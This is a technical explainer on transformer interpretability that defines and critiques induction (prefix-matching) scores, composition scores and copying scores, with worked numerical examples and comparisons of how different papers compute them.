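# Induction scores and compositionality scores for transformers: what they measure and what they miss

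## Attention heads, the residual stream and the induction circuit

Induction scores, composition scores and compositionality measures are numbers that summarise what happens inside a neural network, usually a transformer. Most language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. These measures come mainly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. An induction score measures how strongly an attention head, one of the model's components, completes repeated patterns. A composition score measures how strongly the weights of two heads connect them. A compositionality measure describes how well one can predict the model's internal vector for a whole, such as a phrase, from the vectors for its parts.

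Composition of heads, in which one head works on the output of another, is easy to confuse with compositionality of representations, which is a relation between vectors regardless of which components produced them.

The scores for heads depend on a particular way of describing what a transformer does, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out at the AI company Anthropic in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

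### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. At each position in a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated logits. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, the loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

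The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. In the small model that Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, took apart, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and at any depth it is a plain sum:

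residual stream = embedding + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds remains available to all later components unless one of them cancels it. Since the logits come from the sum of these additions, a researcher can also ask how much each component contributed to any one logit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still bases its account of transformers on this decomposition.

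This picture is simplified. Real models normalise the vector each time a component reads it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor that varies with the input remains. Some newer designs depart further from it. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes "hyper-connections", which widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and use input-dependent matrices to read from them and write to them. The sum above does not hold as written for such a model.

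### What one head does

A head has four weight matrices. At every position, W_Q turns the residual stream into a query, W_K turns it into a key and W_V turns it into a value. In the model of Fittschen and colleagues, each query, key and value has 64 entries. The attention logit, which determines how much position i takes from position j, is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, up to a constant factor. A softmax over all positions up to i turns the attention logits into attention weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, and W_O converts the average into a vector of 768 entries, which the head adds to the residual stream at i. The head's attention pattern is the grid of attention weights for every pair of positions.

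Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, and values matter only through what W_O makes of them. So the four matrices reduce to two products. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. The attention logit is then

(W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and a position j that receives the full attention weight contributes W_OV x(j), with W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK matrix fixes where the head attends and the OV matrix fixes what it writes from there. Both have 768 rows and 768 columns, but their rank is at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to a narrow slice of the residual stream. Two heads can easily use slices that barely overlap, in which case they have next to nothing to do with each other.

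The separation between where a head attends and what it writes has an observable effect on a model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found this effect in one-layer models, where a head can learn that after "keep" appears in a text, "mind" is likely to follow "in" and "bay" is likely to follow "at". A single head that learns both must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind", because what it writes from "keep" does not depend on the position that receives it.

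Two features of current models complicate the algebra. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between i and j. Heads also do not always have fully separate keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, the subject of *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), all the heads in a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector.

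### How an earlier head can affect a later one

A head in a later layer reads the outputs of earlier heads from the residual stream through its queries, keys and values. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines a type of composition for each. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes what a position attends to. In K-composition, the output enters the key and changes which queries a position matches. In V-composition, the output enters the value and changes the information that the later head moves, but not its attention pattern.

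In V-composition, two heads behave like one, because moving information twice is still just moving information. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way. They let a head's attention depend on information that earlier heads have moved, not just on the tokens at each position.

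A short derivation shows where that ability comes from. Take an earlier head that attends from every position to the one before it, and let P be its OV matrix. If e(j) is the embedding of the token at position j, and nothing else has written to the residual stream, then

x(j) = e(j) + P e(j−1)

Substituting this into the attention logit of a later head gives four terms:

- e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) compares the two tokens directly, which is all that a head in the first layer can do.
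- e(i)ᵀ W_QK P e(j−1) compares the current token with the token *before* position j. This is K-composition.
- e(i−1)ᵀ Pᵀ W_QK e(j) compares the token before the current one with the token at j. This is Q-composition.
- e(i−1)ᵀ Pᵀ W_QK P e(j−1) compares the two preceding tokens, and involves both.

The composition score for keys is based on the size of the product W_QK P in the K-composition term, which is central to the induction circuit.

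### The induction circuit, step by step

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model tends to continue with "sat". More generally, it tends to predict B after A B … A, whatever tokens A and B are. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that such heads may account for most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows longer. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones, but the proposal made induction heads one of the best-known components in interpretability research.

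A single head cannot follow the rule. At the second A it would have to attend to B, but nothing in B's embedding shows that A came before it. If it attended to the earlier A instead, it would only copy another A. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirms this on a simplified version of the task. Single-layer models failed, and the models that succeeded had previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next.

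The remedy is to record the predecessor first. Consider the text "A B C A", with the model about to predict the fifth token.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it. It writes the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream, in a different subspace from the current token's identity. If the sequence begins A B, the residual stream at position 2 then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.

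In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the slice that the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at position 2 matches. Suppose a match produces an attention logit of 3 and a mismatch 0:

| Position | Current token | Preceding token (read by the key) | Attention logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.04 |
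| 2 | B | A | 3 | 0.87 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.04 |

The head's OV matrix then reads the *current* token at each position and raises that token's logit in proportion to the attention weight. If full attention adds 5 to a token's logit, B gains 4.35, A gains 0.43 (it occurs twice) and C gains 0.22. If the vocabulary contains only these three tokens and their logits start equal, the probability of B rises from one third to 0.97, and the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.04 if B does come next.

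An attention score of 3 for the match would be too low in a longer text. Among 128 positions, the match would get an attention weight of only 0.14, because the small weights on the 127 mismatches add up. Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into a model with random weights. They set the match's score to 12 on average, which in this idealised arithmetic is enough for a weight above 0.99.

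Their model also shows that the "two-head" circuit depends on components outside the two heads. To attend by position alone, a previous-token head needs queries and keys that are the same whatever the token. The MLP in the lowest layer provides for this by writing, as part of its output, a vector that is constant across positions. Rotary embeddings then make the attention logit depend only on distance. The fast-rotating entries of the query and key put the peak at a distance of one, and the slow-rotating ones push the logits at other distances below zero. When the researchers zeroed that MLP's output, the previous-token head's average attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they restored only the constant vector, it returned to 1.00.

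Removing both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's average attention to the correct position from 0.70 to 0.01. Building the circuit by hand provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether the description is complete enough to build from. After training on 30 million words, the model that started with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 70.5. A model that started from a network already trained on English, with its vocabulary reset, reached 70.9, and one that started from random weights reached 88.4. These results are for one design with 127 million parameters and a circuit that matches on a single preceding token.

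The evidence is weaker for models of about a billion parameters or more. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures the share of repeated synthetic patterns that each model continues correctly after its previous-token heads are removed. In Pythia 1B, the share fell from 4.05% to zero, compared with 4.40% after random heads were removed. In OLMo 1B, it also fell to zero, but from only 1%. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads reduced the share from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.3%.

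Much larger models use the same idea but match on more kinds of information. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended at a second "Aunt", and the model predicted "Sally". Some heads had carried "the last token was Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as in the standard induction circuit. But the heads that later attended there responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from the keys of a selected set of heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they found the standard match of "Mary" with "token after Mary" alongside the match on relatives' names. The circuit also changes with the kind of model. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks instead of writing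 from left to right, and a blank has no visible token from which to form a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that heads which copy from neighbouring positions help to build the query there as well as the key, so the circuit relies on both Q-composition and K-composition.

### Four things a score can describe

In the "A B C A" example, the attention weight of 0.87 on B describes an attention pattern. The gain of 4.35 in B's logit, or the rise in loss after removing the head, is an effect on the output. The size of W_QK P is a relation between weights, which a researcher can compute without running the model on any text. If the researcher can tell from the residual stream at position 2 that A came before, that is a property of the representations.

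To claim a mechanism here is to claim that the previous-token head's output causes the match, the match causes the attention, and the attention raises B's logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes its definition from the philosophy of science: a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon, whereas some models only describe a regularity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers have not agreed on a formal version.

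Any of the four facts can hold even if the mechanism does not. A head may attend to B and write nothing that favours B. A copying head in a one-layer model may raise B's logit without matching earlier text, because B often follows A. Two weight matrices may have a large product along directions that the earlier head seldom uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network's representations can contain information that plays no part in its behaviour. They also warn that a change in output after removing a component shows that the component matters but not what it does, partly because later components can compensate for the loss.

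Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms in two-layer models, where they could trace the circuit through the weights. That kind of tracing was too hard in large models with MLPs, so less than three months later Olsson and colleagues redefined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads* criticises readers who identify a head by its behaviour in a model with billions of parameters and then assume that it implements the two-head circuit. The two-head account is incomplete even for the original two-layer model, where some induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

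Scoring heads one at a time assumes that a single head is the right unit to measure. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, so the required computation is known in advance. Some heads specialised in one factor, others shared the work on a factor, and others contributed to several. When heads share a computation, each may score low on it even though together they perform it well.

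## The prefix-matching score: where a head attends

In the worked example of the induction circuit, the later head put an attention weight of 0.87 on B. The prefix-matching score averages such weights over an input in which each position has one right target. Many papers call it the induction score, but that name is too broad. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the right token and to raise that token's logit, and the score measures only the attention.

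### Definition and a small example

The input is a block of N random tokens and then an exact copy of the block. Write a(t, s) for the attention weight from position t to position s. The token at position t in the second copy also stands at t − N in the first, and the token after that earlier occurrence stands at t − N + 1. The score is the average attention to that position:

score = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1)

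Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, use this formula to find induction heads in language models that transcribe speech. They average the score over 40 random inputs with N = 50.

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, N is 4. At position 5 the current token is A and the target is the B at position 2. At position 6 the target is the C at position 3, and at position 7 it is the D at position 4. A head that gives these targets weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.7, and a perfect head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to and including the current one gives the targets weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of 0.17.

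The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head can attend to the right token for the wrong reason. After "Michael", a head might attend to an earlier "Jordan" because the two words often go together, whether or not they did so in this text. Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences to rule out such heads. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason and adds another, that experiments on human recall also use random word lists. Random tokens also keep the test from depending on what the tokens mean, so Fittschen and colleagues could score models whose embeddings they had just replaced.

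However, few researchers draw from the whole vocabulary. Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) does the same and also draws without replacement, so each token occurs only once in a block and has only one possible continuation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead shuffle the tokens of real documents. This avoids tokens that were very rare in the training data, on which the model may behave erratically.

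### Chance level and block length

The 0.17 in the example is high because the block is short. With N = 50, uniform attention scores about 0.014, and with N = 1,000 about 0.0007. It gives the targets weights of 1/(N+1), 1/(N+2) and so on up to 1/(2N−1). Their sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2 as N grows, so the chance level is roughly 0.69/N. Fittschen and colleagues, who used N = 128, give the chance level as 1/128, or 0.008. That is about right for the start of the second copy, but the average over the whole copy is 0.005. Their randomly initialised model scored 0.006.

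A head without learned structure may attend haphazardly rather than uniformly and hit some targets by luck, which matters most when there are few positions to choose from. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with contexts as short as four tokens and had to shorten the test block to fit. They simulated random attention patterns to see how high a score luck could produce. To exceed chance at the 1% level, a model needed a score of 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. None of the three models had formed induction heads by that standard, although their raw scores looked respectable.

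A longer block also dilutes the attention of a head that matches correctly. Suppose the matching position has an attention logit of 6 and every other position has 0. Halfway through the second copy, the matching position's attention weight is about 0.84 if N is 50 but only 0.21 if N is 1,000. The same head can therefore look strong or mediocre depending on the block length.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports surprisingly high mean scores for four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With N = 1,000, the means range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for Mistral-7B, and the paper describes most heads as having similar scores. A mean of 0.54 would then imply that the typical head puts about half its attention on one position among more than a thousand. That is hard to reconcile with other studies, in which only a small minority of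 heads score high. The figures may be useful for comparing the four models with each other, but not with results from other papers.

### Variants of the average

Aoyama and colleagues include the last position of the second copy and divide by N instead of N − 1. In A B C D A B C D, this adds the attention from the final D to the A at position 5, which is a valid target because it follows the first D. The choice barely matters at ordinary block lengths. With N = 50, a head that averaged 0.7 over the first 49 positions and scored 0 on the last would drop to 0.69.

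The code in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, averages one more entry. It uses all 51 attention weights that reach back exactly 49 places in a 100-token input. The extra one runs from the last token of the first copy to the first token, before anything has repeated. Heads with nothing to match often put most of their attention on the first token. A head that always did so would score about 0.02 from this entry alone, which is above the chance level. A head like 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) in GPT-2 small scores so high that it is still easy to find, but the extra entry could mislead someone studying weak or newly forming heads.

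Some researchers divide by "total attention". The weights from each position add up to 1, so this amounts to dividing by the number of positions counted, and the score depends on which positions those are. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.0007 for an untrained GPT-2 small and uses test prompts of 500 tokens followed by a copy. Uniform attention would score 0.0014 if the divisor covered only the 500 positions in the copy, and 0.0007 if it covered all 1,000. The reported score fits the larger divisor, which would give a perfect head a score of only 0.5.

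With more than two copies, a token can have several earlier occurrences to match. *Rethinking the Role of Scale* uses four copies and adds up the attention to all the valid targets, so splitting attention among them doesn't lower a head's score. Olsson and colleagues also used four copies, but they describe an average over all pairs of a token and a valid target. Each token has one valid target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, which makes six pairs. Its total attention across those three copies is at most 3, so their description, taken literally, again caps a perfect head's score at 0.5.

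| Source | Test input | Sum of attention divided by | Score for uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | start token, 50 tokens twice | N − 1 | 0.014 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 tokens twice, fewer for short contexts | N | 0.014 at N = 50 |
| TransformerLens | 50 tokens twice | N + 1 | 0.014 |
| Mistry and colleagues | 500 tokens twice | total attention | 0.0007 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens twice | N − 1 | 0.0007 |
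| Olsson and colleagues | start token, 25 tokens four times | number of valid pairs | 0.015 |
| *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* | N tokens four times | 3N | about 0.8/N |

### The earlier A or the token after it

A more serious discrepancy is that Olsson and colleagues describe the head's target in three incompatible ways. For the second B in A B C D A B C D, at position 6, their definition begins with "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which would be the A at position 1. They then write, in the next sentence, that the head attends to the token that induction would predict, which is the C at position 3. Elsewhere they write that an induction head attends to "previous instances of the present token", which is the B at position 2. Of the three, only the C fits the circuit they describe.

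*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the score as the attention from the second A to the first A. This wording may be a mistake, because the test sequences include a B directly after the first A, and a score defined this way doesn't use that B. The formulas of Fedorchenko and Alumäe, Aoyama and colleagues, Bajaj and colleagues, and Mistry and colleagues all use the token *after* the earlier occurrence, as does the pseudocode in *Rethinking the Role of Scale*.

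The two targets are adjacent tokens, but they identify different heads. A head that attends to the earlier A is a duplicate-token head. It scores up to 1 if the target is A and close to 0 if the target is B. It doesn't depend on an earlier head, so it can occur in the first layer. A researcher who uses A as the target could therefore mistake duplicate-token heads in the first layer for induction heads, even though the induction circuit can't exist there.

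The mistake is easy to make in code. The blog post *induction heads* describes a first version that looked N places back instead of N − 1 and so measured duplicate-token heads. The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens has separate attention patterns for detecting induction heads and duplicate-token heads.

### Scores on ordinary text

A high score on random tokens shows what a head does when repetition is the only pattern in the input. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the same head may follow more complicated rules on natural text. A head can also score low because it uses the context in other ways and never falls back on plain induction.

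One alternative is to look for repeated pairs in real text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) counts an instance of induction when the text continues A B … A with B and the head's largest attention weight falls on the first B. Each instance is scored yes or no instead of contributing its attention weight to an average. A weight of 0.3 on the first B counts if no other position gets more, but a weight of 0.4 does not count if the first token of the text gets 0.5. In real text, B may also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the A before it, a problem that random tokens avoid.

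*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) corrects for part of this. It divides the attention on a token by the head's mean attention at the same distance, so a value of 1 means no preference. This removes a head's general preference for nearby tokens, but not its preference for particular words. In prose, classic induction accounted for under 2% of attention, excluding attention sinks. Commas, articles and newlines at least 65 tokens back received about a sixth. These shares are for the whole model, so individual heads can still specialize strongly in induction. But they show how unrepresentative the random-token test is of what attention does in prose.

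The kind of random token also matters. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scores the heads of SpiritLM, a model that handles text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. A single score per head would hide any difference between the three. The paper also measures attention on real speech, where the heads with the highest scores for speech put relatively more attention on matching speech tokens in slow speech than in fast speech.

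### What attention weights leave out

The prefix-matching score uses only attention weights, but what a head moves also depends on the size of the value vector at each position. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the correct target and 0.1 to the rest, so its prefix-matching contribution is 0.3. The value vector at the first token may be tiny because the head attends there by default. If its length is 0.1 and the other value vectors have length 2, the weighted vector from the target has length 0.6, compared with 0.06 from the first token and at most 0.2 from the rest. Most of what the head moves then comes from the target, despite the low score.

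Feucht and colleagues adjust for this with value-weighted attention. They multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescale the products to sum to 1. In the example, the products are 0.06, 0.6 and 0.2, and the target's share rises from 0.30 to 0.70. A simpler remedy, which TransformerLens's head detector offers as an option, is to exclude the first token from the comparison. This removes the attention that rests on the first token but still treats all the other value vectors as equally long.

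Neither adjustment shows what the head does to the output. Two value vectors of the same length can push the logits in opposite directions. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues compared the value-weighted score with a causal measure, how much each head's output raises the probability of the next random token. The correlation was 0.63, so the value-weighted score accounts for about 40% of the variation in the causal one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts who receives an object in a sentence. It reports that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the model's five highest scorers for induction, but only among the top 20 by direct contribution to the next token on the same kind of input.

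The score also doesn't show how the head finds its target. Olsson and colleagues examined this in the weights of small attention-only models. They measured how far each head's QK matrix matches the current token with what earlier previous-token heads write, and the result correlated well with the prefix-matching score. They checked this only in small models, so a high score in a large model is by itself no evidence for the two-head circuit.

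### Why cut-offs are conventions

Olsson and colleagues noted from the start that their measurements form a continuum, although some heads score far above chance. The definition includes no threshold for counting a head as an induction head. Fittschen and colleagues use 0.3, and 0.5 for previous-token heads, which they identify by average attention to the preceding position. A threshold of 0.1 would include quite different heads. In Llama-2-7b, head 13.23 reaches about 0.20 on the value-weighted score, but Feucht and colleagues class it among the heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens.

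*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sets the cutoff partly from the data. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and keeps the heads up to the elbow, the rank at which the curve bends most sharply. It then drops any heads that score below 0.1 and adds back any excluded heads that score above 0.3. If nine heads score above 0.1 and four of those score above 0.3, the rule selects nine heads when the elbow falls at rank 12 and four when it falls at rank 3. The rule adapts to each model, but the 0.1 and 0.3 thresholds are still chosen by hand.

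Others rank the heads and take a fixed share or number. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2%, which is about three heads in GPT-2 small and 20 in Llama 2 7B. Fedorchenko and Alumäe take the top ten for one of their experiments, or about 5% of the heads in Gemma 2-2B and 1.2% in Ministral 3-3B. Ranking avoids comparing raw scores across models, but it labels some heads as induction heads in every model, even one that has learned nothing.

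Mistry and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if its attention peaked one place after the earlier occurrence of the current token, compared with offsets of up to ten places in either direction. The height of the peak did not matter. With 21 possible offsets, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass this test by chance. The untrained model had four such heads, and after training on Wikipedia text it had 20.

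### Where high-scoring heads sit

The early surveys avoided cut-offs by showing every head. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers about 40 open models, including several tiny ones that Nanda trained for interpretability research. Each model has a heatmap of layers against heads, where a cell's colour shows the head's average attention to the token after the previous copy of the current one. The test is the same for every model, so readers can compare models directly.

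In 2022, Olsson and colleagues plotted prefix-matching scores by layer for their own models. In small models without MLPs, the induction heads formed in the last layer. In small models with MLPs, they shifted towards the second-to-last layer once the models had five or six layers. In the largest models, with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the layers. The small models also had a sharper division between high and low scorers, which makes a cut-off less arbitrary for them, although it is also less necessary there.

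Later findings agree only in part. Yin and Steinhardt found most of the top-scoring heads in early-middle layers across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Bajaj and colleagues found no common pattern across Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. They contrasted this with earlier work on OPT-66B, which had found clustering in middle and deep layers.

Even within one design, the positions of high-scoring heads can depend on chance. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times, starting its layers from the same random weights but changing the embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Heads scored above 0.3 in 12 different positions, but no position had a score that high in all three runs. Across the 144 heads, the scores from one run had a correlation of 0.01 with those from another. When the layers came from a model already trained on English, the correlation was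 0.97.

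## Copying scores: what a head writes

In the worked example of the induction circuit, the later head put 0.87 of its attention on B, and its OV matrix then added 4.35 to B's logit, raising B's probability from one third to 0.97. Suppose another head attends in the same way, but its OV matrix subtracts 4.35 instead. B's probability then falls from one third to below 0.01. Both heads get the same prefix-matching score, because that score measures only where a head attends, which is half of induction. Copying scores measure the other half, how far a head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

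### Measuring copying from the weights

A head's OV matrix turns one residual stream vector into another, so it does not refer to tokens directly. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply it by the embedding matrix W_E on one side and the unembedding matrix W_U on the other:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of M corresponds to one attended token and lists what full attention to that token adds to every logit. Each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read one by one.

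Elhage and colleagues summarise them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens that M only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that mixture. Most mixtures contain both positive and negative weights, so an eigenvector might give plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to a plural word would then raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular words.

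The usual score, eigenvalue positivity, is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. In a random matrix the positive and negative eigenvalues balance, so the chance level is 0. For a 64-by-64 matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers, the score is usually within 0.05 of 0. Some eigenvalues are complex, but they come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

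The score also takes little compute. A head with 64-entry values has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same as those of the much smaller 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. They reached the same conclusion by inspecting the matrices' entries. None of these ten is an induction head, because a single layer cannot contain the induction circuit. They attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next and raise the predicted probability of those tokens, whether or not the current token has occurred before. A high copying score alone is therefore no better evidence of induction than a high prefix-matching score alone.

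### A perfect score without copying

Eigenvalue positivity can also be wrong about copying itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, and write the matrix with one row for each attended token. (This is the transpose of M, which has the same eigenvalues.)

| Attended token | Added to token 1's logit | Added to token 2's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | −3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, so they are 1 and 2, and the score is 1, the maximum. Yet the head promotes token 2 whichever token it attends to. Attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 2, so if the two logits start equal, token 1's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

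This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction, only 11 degrees apart. Token 1 is the vector (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1). The matrix leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). Both eigenvalues are positive, but token 1 is a small difference between two large vectors, and stretching one more than the other changes its first entry from 1 to −1.

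Elhage and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned that positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix is "copying on average". They also doubted that copying has a single right definition. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research likewise reported that the OV matrices of induction heads in two-layer models partly match tokens with similar meanings.

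As alternatives, Elhage and colleagues considered looking at the diagonal of M directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser count only requires the token's own logit to be among the few it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. The diagonal is closely related to the eigenvalues because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues always have the same sum. In the example, that sum is 3, and the strong self-promotion of token 2 hides the self-suppression of token 1.

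Exchanging the rows and columns of the example leaves the eigenvalues and the diagonal unchanged, but raises the ranking measure from 50% to 100%. Attending to token 1 now changes the two logits by −1 and −3, and attending to token 2 changes them by 2 and 4. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so attending to either token now raises that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, even though token 1's logit falls. But the ranking measure ignores the size of the margin, so a token whose logit is 0.01 above the others counts as much as one whose logit is 10 above them.

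Elhage and colleagues found that none of these measures was fully robust. They kept eigenvalue positivity because mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance and because, for the heads they studied, the score agreed with manual inspection and with the other measures. This is a fair defence for small models that the researchers had also examined by hand, but it is weaker for a large model in which the score is the only evidence.

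### Matching and copying in the weights of induction heads

Eigenvalue positivity can also describe matching. In the K-composition term of the attention logit, a matrix compares the current token with the token before position j. Positive eigenvalues mean that the head attends more to j when the two tokens are the same, as induction requires. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head of a two-layer model by the eigenvalue positivity of this matrix and of M. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are high.

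"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the objection that this result might be circular, since these heads were first noticed for their unusually large K-composition and one axis of the plot again describes the K-composition term. It replies that a large matrix need not have positive eigenvalues, and that K-composition gives no reason to expect them in the OV matrix either.

The answer is sound within limits. Multiplying a matrix by −1 leaves its size unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so selecting heads by size could just as well have picked ones that avoid matches. The plot supports the two-head account for this model, which has no MLPs between the heads and the logits.

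MLPs complicate the weight-based measure because later heads don't read raw embeddings. For GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) replaces W_E with the first MLP's output for each token, treating this output as the model's effective embedding. The result then depends on that choice as well as on the head.

### Measuring copying on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues wanted a score that would also work in large models, so they measured the head's output on test inputs. They ran the model on 25 random tokens, took what the head added to the residual stream, and converted it directly into logits with the unembedding matrix. They subtracted the mean, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, and set negative values to zero. The score compares the remaining rise in the attended token's logit with the rise across all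 the tokens in the sample, and they averaged it over ten samples.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and a head attending to B adds 3 to A's logit, 6 to B's, −2 to C's and −3 to D's. The mean is 1, so the centred values are 2, 5, −3 and −4. With negative values set to zero, the total is 7, and B's share is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Olsson and colleagues rescale the ratio to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended one. They give the maximum before rescaling as 0.5, which would make sense if the denominator counted the attended token's rise twice. A plain share would reach 1. With the double counting, the example would score 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a rescaled plain share.

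On either reading, the chance level is roughly −0.9, not zero, because a head that raises tokens without regard to where it attends would give the attended token about 1/25 of the total rise. The calculation also discards negative values, so a head that strongly lowers the attended token's logit scores −1, as does a head that leaves that logit unchanged and raises others. A negative score therefore does not imply that the head suppresses the attended token.

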